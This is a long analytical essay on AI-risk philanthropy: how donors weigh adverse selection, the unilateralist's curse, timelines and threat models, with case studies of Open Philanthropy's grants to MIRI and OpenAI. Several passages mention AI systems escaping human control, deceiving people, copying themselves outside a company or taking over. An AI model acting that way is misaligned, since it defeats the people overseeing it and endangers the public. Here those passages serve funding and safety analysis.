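| Janus, who explores how AI models behave | $50,000 | A bet on his own taste |
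| *Inference Magazine*, for a public debate | About $25,000 | Would not fund it again |
| Conferences on agent foundations | $20,000 | Still keen |
| *Palladium*, a political magazine | $15,000 | More a thing that somebody should fund |

Ngo's $460,000 is a tiny share of the field's money, and he holds unusual views that took him years to develop. If he gave as a typical funder would, he would hardly change the total. By backing what only he would back, he might find something that everyone else has missed. He also thinks that a few people are far better than the rest at this kind of thinking, and that their success is not luck, so he has lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people. He planned to spend most of his next year's budget on research assistants for his own work.

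The argument about the size of Ngo's gifts is sound. A large funder that relied entirely on one person's taste could distort the whole field, but if Ngo is wrong, the field loses very little. His evidence about the people he chose is weaker. The three gifts based on his own taste, $200,000 in total, went to people with whom he has his most productive research discussions. Good discussions are some evidence of ability, but they also reflect how much two people already agree.

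Independent donors' choices may also overlap more than they realise. Ngo gave Lightcone $100,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched his donation. Lightcone was also Mowshowitz's first choice, and the evaluator who described the gaps left by Good Ventures suggested it too. Losing its largest funder left Lightcone with a real shortfall, but a group with this many admirers among unconventional donors is no longer obscure. Ngo did not know about the match when he gave. Donors who do know about a match should ask whether the matching money would otherwise have gone to another group they like.

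### Whether somebody has already said no

The main objection to this way of giving is that good projects tend to find money, so there may be a reason the others are still looking. Economists call this adverse selection, where the choices left for a newcomer are worse than average because better-informed people have already taken the good ones.

Suppose half of all unusual projects are good. Three knowledgeable funders examine every project, and each backs a good one 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Then 6.4% of the good projects and 51.2% of the bad ones will get no backing from any of them. A project that all three refuse therefore has an 11% chance of being good, down from 50%.

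The right conclusion depends on why the project has no money. The chance that it is good is still 50% if none of the three funders has heard of it, or if they refused because it might embarrass them or because the law does not let them pay for it. If the second and third funders copied the first, the three refusals count as one, and the chance is 33%. Mowshowitz similarly calls an opportunity a great trade if the donor knows that others have missed it only through ignorance.

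A donor should therefore ask an applicant who else has considered the project and what they said, then check with those funders. The funders may not answer frankly. Moskovitz chose not to explain his decisions in detail because critics used each detail to start another argument. This spared him some trouble, but other donors found it harder to tell whether he had turned a group down because he considered it ineffective or because supporting it would have taken too much of his energy. Readers of Mowshowitz's guide have a similar problem. They cannot tell whether he left a group out because he thinks its work is a poor use of money, because it asked him to remove it, or because he never had time to study it.

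A donor's private knowledge helps only when it concerns something the other funders did not know. If a foundation rejected a research plan because it considered the theory wrong, learning that the researcher is hard-working and honest should barely change the donor's estimate of the plan's chances. But if the foundation doubted that the researcher could finish anything, a donor who has worked with that person may have a good reason to disagree.

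### When one mistaken donor is enough

Adverse selection might waste a donor's money, but a related problem called the unilateralist's curse can harm everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, all then at Oxford, gave it that name. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of whether it will do good. The action goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic.

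Suppose ten donors consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly backing it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one donor funds it, even though each is right nine times out of ten.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide. One way to do this is to fund a project only when at least one other donor agrees. The table shows how this rule would affect the harmful project, and a good but unusual project that each of the ten donors has a 30% chance of recognising as good.

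| Donors who must agree | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | 85% |
| Three | 7% | 62% |

Requiring a second supporter removes more than half of the danger and rules out relatively few good projects. Requiring a third removes most of the remaining danger, but the donors then miss nearly two in five good projects. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the bad project would do. If it would only waste the money, one supporter should be enough.

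Most of Ngo's grants fall under that exception. If a theorist's ideas come to nothing, the donor has lost $100,000 and little else has changed. The curse is a much better reason for caution about a campaign that could turn one party against AI regulation, or about research that might help companies build more powerful systems. In those cases other people bear most of the harm, and a wiser donor who later refuses to fund the work cannot undo it.

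A single donor can pay for a $50,000 stunt, but a national advertising campaign usually needs several donors, so large projects already face something like the two-donor rule. The odds of a project being funded also depend on whether the donors decide independently. If all ten follow the same adviser, they effectively make one decision, and the harmful project's chance of funding falls from 65% to 10%, while the good project's falls from 97% to 30%.

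A donor who suspects the unilateralist's curse should find out whether other funders refused because they expected harm. Refusals for lack of staff are no warning, even from ten foundations, but a single refusal from a foundation that thought the project would speed up AI is a serious one, even if the donor disagrees. Before giving, the donor should at least hear that foundation's argument and discuss it with someone who has no stake in the project.

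Large funders can make this kind of mistake too. Open Philanthropy alone decided to make its grant to OpenAI, and critics of the grant see it as an example. Moskovitz's defence, that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, is an argument about *q*. If he is right, the grant did little harm and, for the same reason, little of the good that OpenAI's later success might suggest.

A dominant funder can also make the opposite mistake, by rejecting good work. When one foundation supplies 80% of a group's budget, as Good Ventures often did, its refusal can end work that nine other donors admire but cannot afford to fund. Requiring every donor to wait for the largest one to agree would prevent some harmful projects, but it would also let that funder's political worries and lack of time limit the whole field.

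## Beliefs about how the danger arises and how much time is left

A foundation may reject a project because it is preparing for a different catastrophe, or because it expects one sooner. "AI could be catastrophic" could refer to several different events, and a grant that helps prevent one may do nothing about the others.

### Four routes to catastrophe

| What goes wrong | Grants this favours |
|---|---|
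| An AI system escapes human control | Alignment research, tests for deception, control methods, a pause |
| People misuse AI to make weapons or attack networks | Defences against disease, cybersecurity, limits on access to dangerous models |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Research on coups, outside oversight of AI companies and governments |
| AI systems acting for different people or countries come into conflict | Research on how AI systems bargain, cooperate and communicate |

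Donors who fear an escape can point out that AI companies admit they don't know how to prevent one. Berger and Oehlsen cite OpenAI's 2023 statement that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. But a method that made AI perfectly obedient would not stop an owner from using it as a weapon. It could even make a coup easier, since obedient machines could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A donor who mainly fears a coup might therefore prefer to fund Forethought, a research group that has studied how AI could help people seize power.

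Some organisations specialise in conflict between AI systems. Macroscopic Ventures gave $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how advanced systems can work together. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, which sets rules for one of its calls for proposals, excludes alignment and interpretability work on single AI agents. An excellent proposal for detecting lies in one model would therefore be rejected under that call, even if the reviewers were very worried about AI.

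Preventing one catastrophe can make another more likely. If only two or three companies are allowed to hold the most powerful models, terrorists will find it harder to get one, but those companies will have more power over everyone else. Some grants help against several dangers. Better security at AI companies, for example, makes it harder for criminals or a foreign state to steal a model, and harder for a model to copy itself to computers outside the company.

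The level of risk doesn't affect a donor's comparison of two grants that address the same danger, but it does when the dangers differ. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes reducing the risk of an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup. The second kind of work helps only if people stay in control.

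Two donors who agree about what each group would achieve can still rank the groups differently if they disagree about how likely AI is to take over. Suppose one group would remove 0.1% of the risk of an AI takeover, and another, which works on coups, would make a future without a takeover 0.05% better. A donor who puts the takeover risk at 10% values the first group at 0.01% of a good future (0.1% × 10%) and the second at 0.045% (0.05% × 90%). A donor who puts the risk at 50% values them at 0.05% and 0.025%, and so prefers the first group.

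### The aims of three funders

Macroscopic, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences seem to be preparing for different things. *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), a wiki entry on the Swiss funder, lists its aims as preventing conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk and a New York University programme on the minds and moral status of non-humans. Macroscopic says its budget of up to $100 million a year also covers investments and animal welfare, so it probably spends less than that on AI risk.

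Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists four themes in the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience: defence against biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The first two are mainly about misuse. Only model safety clearly includes loss of control, and the last theme mostly concerns harms short of catastrophe. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list, so outsiders cannot tell which theme gets the most money.

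Schmidt Sciences funds academic research. Its safety programme offers up to $5 million for technical work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems, according to *Funding* (2026), a directory of funders. It also offered $300,000 to $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deception by language models. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others in a call offering up to $10 million in total for research on groups of AI agents. Manifund says most of Schmidt's wider AI portfolio goes to beneficial uses of AI and to speeding up progress, some of which a donor who wants a pause would consider harmful.

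Given these aims, a team working on vaccines against engineered diseases fits the OpenAI Foundation best, an interpretability laboratory fits Schmidt Sciences, and a group studying how AI systems make threats fits Macroscopic. A campaign to pause AI development does not fit any of them well.

### How timelines change a grant's worth

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI with a given level of ability will arrive. Suppose a training programme takes five years to produce results and is worthless if decisive AI arrives first. If it doesn't, the programme does 1.5 times as much good as a quick policy project. A donor who sees a 10% chance of decisive AI arriving first should expect the programme to do 1.35 times as much good as the policy project (90% of 1.5), and so should fund the programme. A donor with a shorter timeline, who puts that chance at 50%, should expect it to do only 0.75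 times as much good and fund the policy project instead.

Forethought gives examples of grants that suit each view. Outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior posts, and building up AI safety research in China do more good if AI takes longer to arrive. Detailed plans for using today's safety methods are most useful if it arrives soon.

People may make some of the most important decisions after powerful AI arrives, so treating its arrival as a deadline is too simple. Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier, considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make this person 40% more effective each year until 2036 and have no effect after that. Levin takes rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, for how the total importance of decisions is spread over time: 15% before 2029,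 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. The student gives up the 15% and gains 40% of the 45%, which is 18%, so the degree is slightly worthwhile.

Levin then assumes that work before 2029 does three times as much good as work in the following eight years, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies matter. Levin also assumes that work after 2036 does a third as much good. Under these assumptions, the share of importance before 2029 rises to 44%, and the share from 2029 to 2036 becomes 43%. The student now gives up 44% to gain 17%, so the degree is a clear mistake.

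Levin says these multipliers may be completely wrong, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the next eight years. Donors paying for training face the same calculation, and few could say with confidence whether the ratio is above 1.2.

Forethought doubts that donors should concentrate on the shortest timelines. In a research note it calls rough, Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% better if AI fully automates AI research by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline is therefore worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger cut, but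 donors probably can't because new organisations need time to hire. Forethought therefore thinks donors' money can do the most to reduce takeover risk if AI is closer to ten years away than two.

This argument is reasonable for a foundation with billions to spend, but weaker for someone with $50,000, who can find a researcher able to use the money this month.

### Giving now or investing to give later

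Beliefs about timing also affect when donors give. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should invest now and spend most of their money once AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers could also do jobs that organisations now struggle to fill, so a foundation could expand a good project very quickly. MacAskill has suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their present charitable budget before the end of 2029, while critics have proposed 30% to 50%.

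The critics' best point is that most donors who expect an AI boom already own AI shares. If all these donors' wealth grows tenfold, the field will have ten times as much to spend. Under logarithmic returns, each dollar will then do a tenth as much good, and donors will gain nothing by waiting. MacAskill and Davidson's case for waiting depends on AI workers creating so many new uses for money that the good done per dollar falls more slowly than wealth grows. It also depends on donors remaining willing to give and people still being in control. MacAskill and Davidson concede that learning to give well on a large scale may take real-world experience that AI cannot speed up, and that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

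People who own shares in AI companies have disagreed about the same question. In 2025 some people in the field urged these shareholders to sell most of the shares they planned to donate and give the money away at once. Those urging this expected a large amount of new money to arrive within a year or two, and thought relationships with politicians had to begin before a crisis. They also argued that AI shares would do best if powerful AI came soon, which is when donors would most regret having waited.

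One donor said that waiting a year makes people wiser. The donor had put money into a donor-advised fund and regretted it after deciding that the best opportunities were political. Others answered that people learn more by giving than by waiting.

Later events give a partial test. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, roughly an eighth of its value when it listed in November 2026. Annual funding for AI risk grew a little over threefold between 2025 and 2026. Under logarithmic returns, a donor who kept Anthropic shares could therefore do about two and a half times as much good by giving in 2026 as by giving in 2025. New shares issued in between would reduce this advantage somewhat, and the calculation leaves out anything an early gift helped to build.

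Most Anthropic employees still have to wait until spring 2027 to sell their shares. If annual funding has passed about $4.4 billion by then, eight times the 2025 total, waiting will have gained them nothing at the listing price. The people who urged early sales were right that funding would increase greatly, but they seem to have underestimated how much the shares would rise. Others were wrong about when the money would come, including a commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* who gave Anthropic only a 30% chance of listing by the end of 2028.

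An employee has less to gain from holding shares today than in 2025, since another eightfold rise would value Anthropic at $12 trillion. Selling some shares as soon as the rules allow and keeping the rest is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure when powerful AI will come.

### How hard it is to make AI safe

Whether to fund research or efforts to delay AI depends on how much work remains and how long people have to do it before dangerous AI arrives.

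- If the job needs two years' work at today's pace, AI companies will probably finish it without help, and a donor should worry more about misuse or coups.
- If it needs six years' work, a donor could close the gap by making research 20% faster or by delaying dangerous AI by a year, and should choose whichever is cheaper.
- If it needs thirty years' work, research would have to go six times as fast. A long delay then looks like the only hope.

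Technical research is most valuable to donors who think the problem is moderately hard. Donors may cut their research grants if they are so optimistic that they think more research is unnecessary, or so pessimistic that they think it won't help.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that researchers in the field generally did not think current work was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered enough of the plausible approaches. This is an argument for delaying AI development, but also for funding researchers with new ideas. The survey came before AI agents began to beat experts at fixing well-understood faults, so some of those researchers may be more hopeful now.

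Leaders of organisations in the field still disagree. At a 2026 meeting on existential risk, some thought that companies had largely corrected the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought that today's models were still seriously misaligned, and that the same faults in a much more powerful system could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research is a real plan.

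### What people who take the risk seriously believe

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to judge how important each of 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security was, and how likely work on it was to succeed. According to the paper's summary, the specialists rated early warning and monitoring highly, including tests for dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive abilities, and ways to oversee AI agents. A donor who has already chosen technical research can use the ranking, but 53 people is a small sample for 105 areas. The survey also left out advocacy and most policy work, so it can't help anyone choose between research and a campaign.

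In February, the organisers of the 2026 meeting asked attendees the broader question of how likely extinction or permanent loss of human power is before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees, many of them heads of organisations, agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate was 25%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Asked which three of 14 kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and persuading companies. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

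Nearly three quarters of respondents wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over. Those who expected general AI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on preventing AI itself from taking over, while those who expected general AI later leaned clearly towards less. This is evidence that timelines affect priorities.

The results warrant some caution. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike, and that popular papers at the meeting had promoted the danger of human takeovers. The question was also ambiguous. Some attendees may have wanted more money for everything, while others may have been dividing a fixed sum. A vote for "less" spending on AI takeover might only mean that the voter thought other work was more neglected.

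Forecasts of general AI vary even more, partly because people define it differently.

| Who | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on a forecasting panel | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 2047 |
| Leaders at the 2026 meeting | AI and robots can fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | Median 2033 |
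| Ryan Greenblatt | AI fully automates research on AI | 50% by March 2031 |
| Shane Legg | AI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Under the panel's definition, AI must match professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that such AI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the typical expert gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

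Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, set a much lower bar, which he calls "minimal AGI". He had earlier put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On 25 November 2026 he said the chance of reaching it before 2028 was over 50% and gave 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Legg and a panel member who says 2050 therefore disagree by less than their dates suggest, but different definitions can hardly explain a gap of twenty years.

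Recent experience favours the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Forecasters who were accurate over 18 months may not be accurate over ten years, but a donor who relies on the panel should probably assume earlier dates than it gives.

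These differences affect the value of a grant. On a typical expert's forecast, a five-year training programme would keep well over 80% of its value if decisive AI arrived when the panel's definition was met, but less than half if it arrived when Greenblatt's was met.

Many forecasters also give wide ranges for when powerful AI will arrive. Earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting it soon, put an 80% chance on AI matching top experts at almost every mental task between 2027 and sometime after 2050. A donor with a range that wide should fund both quick and slow projects, and so should a donor whose median is ten years later. Their grants may therefore be more alike than their medians suggest.

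### How much these beliefs explain

Beliefs about how AI could cause a catastrophe seem to explain much of the difference between Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, whose aims correspond to different dangers. Donors with different priorities can also fund the same organisation. For example, Macroscopic has funded the Institute for Law and AI. The Astralis Foundation, which focuses on AI safety in Europe and Asia, supports the institute's European team.

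Among the leaders at the 2026 meeting, those with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Nobody asked the leaders what they fund, so their answers can't show how much of the difference in grants comes from beliefs.

Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris have similar fears about AI but support different work. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and Dickens puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%. Shlegeris works on technical methods of control, while Dickens gives to PauseAI US. They seem to disagree mostly about which approaches can still work.

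Moskovitz and Tallinn both want AI companies to slow down, but only Tallinn kept supporting most of Lightcone Infrastructure's work. Moskovitz withdrew for largely personal reasons. In 2026 he joined Tallinn in financing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, with Moskovitz contributing $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. Neither the split over Lightcone nor the later cooperation seems to have resulted from a change in either man's view of what AI might do.

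## Judging whether an organisation is any good

Donors who all want to fund alignment research may still disagree about who can do it well, so one may fund a laboratory that another considers a waste of money. They have to judge several qualities in an organisation, and each needs its own evidence.

| What a donor judges | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Finished projects, sound accounts, staff who stay | A group may do the wrong thing very well |
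| Honesty | Open admission of failures, claims that outsiders can check | Candour about small faults can hide large ones |
| Judgement | Written forecasts, good reasons for dropping a project | Luck can look like foresight |
| Past results | Methods that others use, new laws, trained people | Someone else might have done the same work |
| Plans for growth | Work by recent recruits | The founders may be much better than anyone they can hire |
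| Chance of harm | The worries of critics and former staff | The people who would suffer may have no say |

An organisation can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Competence makes a group with a harmful plan more harmful, so a donor who thinks a group is lobbying for a bad law should count its skill against it. Honesty affects every other judgement because donors get most of their information about a group from the group itself.

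### Why results teach donors so little

A company that sells a useless product loses customers, but a useless safety group gets no such warning before a catastrophe. Its donors also have no direct experience of its service, because they aren't the people it is trying to protect.

Policy work is even harder to assess because much of it is private. Someone who persuades an official to change a rule usually lets the official take the credit, and may lose access by boasting. Several groups have often asked for the same change, so the group with the most impressive list of victories may just be the one most willing to claim them.

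Even results that donors can count build up slowly. Suppose a good lobbying group gets one bill in three passed and a mediocre one gets one in five. A donor who initially thinks a group is equally likely to be either, then sees two of its five bills pass, should be only 62% confident that it is good. If only one of the five passes, the donor should be 45% confident. Some advocacy groups might close before they have worked on five bills.

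With so little feedback, donors fall back on arguments, expert opinions and personal impressions. Holden Karnofsky relied on all of these in three decisions that he and his colleagues explained publicly.

### The Singularity Institute in 2012

Before Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly ones that help the world's poor. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a post, GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, discussed it with Karnofsky in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn valued its annual conference and hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a misbehaving AI. Karnofsky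 compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique raising three objections to the institute's theory. The institute wanted to work out how to build "Friendly" AI, meaning a vastly intelligent AI with goals that suited humanity. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the world's cleverest experts had checked the design, switching on such a system would have a more than 90% chance of going disastrously wrong, because nobody could have tested it first.

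Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent, by contrast, acts on its own conclusions. He expected even very powerful AI to work as a tool by default, and thought people could use it to study safety before they built any agents. His third objection was that the institute's scenario needed too many specific things to happen. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

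He therefore expected the institute's work to have no effect, and thought that any effect it did have would increase the risk.

The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about competence. The institute had few impressive endorsements, no clear targets to measure it against, and a high opinion of its own rationality that its achievements did not support. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, equal to 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation anyway. He still considered preventing human extinction a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a donor-advised fund until they had a better option.

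Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's new executive director, saw a draft and agreed with much of it, especially about past competence. Karnofsky counted this agreement in the institute's favour. In a longer reply, Muehlhauser said that at least three staff members now checked the accounts and that the institute had won judgments against two former employees for the full sum, but had recovered only a few thousand dollars. He had already found much to fix when he first phoned the institute's advisers, most of whom said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

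Muehlhauser did not concede on the theory. He argued that a powerful tool could also be dangerous and that designing one safely needed the same experts. He also argued that agents would be more useful than tools, and so more profitable. Even if the first six teams carefully built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

They also used different standards. Muehlhauser compared the institute with the very few other groups working on AI risk, and thought it would be easier to reform than to replace. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for money. He added that an institute with a broad mission, such as reducing AI risk by any useful means, needed a better team than one with a narrow task, because donors had less to check its work against. Donors who had already decided to spend on AI risk had good reason to prefer Muehlhauser's comparison, unless they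 could save the money for a later group.

Karnofsky was largely right about the organisation, as its director admitted. It improved its controls, and in 2013 it changed its name and made technical research its main work. His view of tools has held up less well, since AI companies now sell agents that act for hours without supervision, much as Muehlhauser expected. But the companies developed these agents by building and testing one model after another, which is closer to the experimental path Karnofsky had in mind than to perfecting a theory first.

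### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

Four years later, Karnofsky's new organisation, Open Philanthropy, considered giving the same institute, MIRI, $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. At the time, MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, mostly on agent foundations.

MIRI chose five recent results for review. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a large grant would pay for more people like them. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plan. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

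Most reviewers thought the work was technically serious but unimpressive. One paper was a clear exception, and its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Another got very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They broadly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

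The advisers disagreed about how hopeful to be. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy accepted that he might see something the others had missed. Its staff felt they could defend any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they settled on $500,000 largely because it seemed to signal the right level of approval.

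The staff favoured giving something mostly for other reasons. They thought MIRI might attract new researchers to the field and had ideas unlike anyone else's. They also credited it with an early, detailed description of the problem of aligning an AI's values. But they worried that its undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the whole subject.

MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were reasonable, although settling some of them would take longer conversations. Before the reviews began, it had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time to understand the work. If that was true, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence against the research. But any group with a poor theory could offer the same defence, and Open Philanthropy saw no better test than the reviews.

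MIRI's next grant came sooner than planned, in October 2017, and was much larger. It provided $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, about half MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. An outstanding machine-learning researcher who cared about safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants on AI risk by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments.

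One enthusiast among many sceptics is weak evidence that research is good, particularly if the funder has been looking for one. Suppose any given expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre theory. If twelve experts read it, there is a 72% chance that at least one will love it. The review was better evidence for Open Philanthropy's weaker claim that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable, which was enough for a funder that likes long shots.

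In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, on a committee's recommendation. It saw the basic arguments for and against much as before. While the two grants overlapped, MIRI received about $2.6 million a year from them, five times the first grant. Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research had improved only a little, so most of the increase must have come from how it weighed a small chance of great success and from its growing confidence in the field.

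Deep learning did produce today's powerful AI, and MIRI now mainly campaigns for a halt. Both facts fit the advisers' doubts about MIRI's research. But the staff also expected MIRI to do good in ways they could not foresee, and donors can disagree about whether it has. A donor who wants a pause can count the campaign as a late benefit of the grants, while one who thinks the campaign does harm must count it against the grants.

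### The seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was 60 times as large as its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. It would pay $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join the board and help one other director oversee safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the reasoning behind the grant. The staff thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. They preferred to be close to an organisation that could matter in many different situations rather than bet on one line of research so far ahead. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and more analysis of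 future policy problems. The staff wrote that the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, so the grant's critics and defenders are right to judge it by what Karnofsky's board seat achieved.

An early objection was that Open Philanthropy gave up much more than $30 million for its seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* was a response to people who had called the seat a bargain because OpenAI's founders had spoken of raising $1 billion. It argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was the approval of a respected funder of AI safety. On this view, Open Philanthropy also lent OpenAI its reputation, which made it easier for OpenAI to present itself as a safety project.

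The other main objection, that the grant sped up AI, depends on what would have replaced the money. The grant paid $10 million a year, nearly a third of the roughly $32 million OpenAI spent in 2017. Moskovitz thinks that without it OpenAI would have raised more from its other donors or created its profit-making company before 2019. He hopes the grant slowed OpenAI a little by delaying that step. Critics doubt that OpenAI would have shared control of its board if it had equally good offers elsewhere. Moskovitz answers that young companies routinely give seats to large backers and that Sam Altman was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined.

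Defenders also say the seat brought influence. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a forum discussion from 2023, one defender credited the seat with helping to shift OpenAI's emphasis towards alignment. A critic replied that adding even a thousandth of a percent to the race between AI companies might outweigh this. Neither could offer much proof. Moskovitz has said that Karnofsky made room on the board for worries about safety, but that legal limits may prevent anyone from giving details. Donors therefore have to rely on the word of people who were present and who also approved the grant.

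Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists Karnofsky as one of six directors at the end of 2017. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Some people who had supported the grant think it had no further value after that.

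These events are consistent with both views of the grant. Critics think Open Philanthropy lent OpenAI credibility and lost its influence when it mattered most. Defenders can reply that a few years of influence were still worth having. Open Philanthropy was clearly right that OpenAI would become extremely important, but that importance increases any good or harm the grant did without showing which was greater.

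Christiano has now taken up the inside approach himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it a lot if it acted well. In response to the problem Hoffman raised, he says that his presence is not an endorsement and that people should judge AI companies on behaviour they can verify from outside.

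### What friends know

When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Both men had advised on the MIRI grant a year earlier, and Amodei had read a draft of the 2012 critique, as had Cari Tuna and Nick Beckstead, who later led the investigation of MIRI.

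An innocent explanation for the overlap is that very few people then understood this research, and most of them knew one another. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work. It preferred to review recent papers partly because Christiano might have worked with MIRI on older ones. A funder that ruled out everyone with a personal connection would have lost its best-informed advisers.

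Donors who know people in the field can learn things that applications don't show. A former colleague knows whether a researcher finishes projects, admits mistakes and treats junior staff decently. A housemate at OpenAI could tell Karnofsky whether its leaders talked about safety when donors weren't present. But friends also share assumptions, enjoy each other's company and may benefit from the grant.

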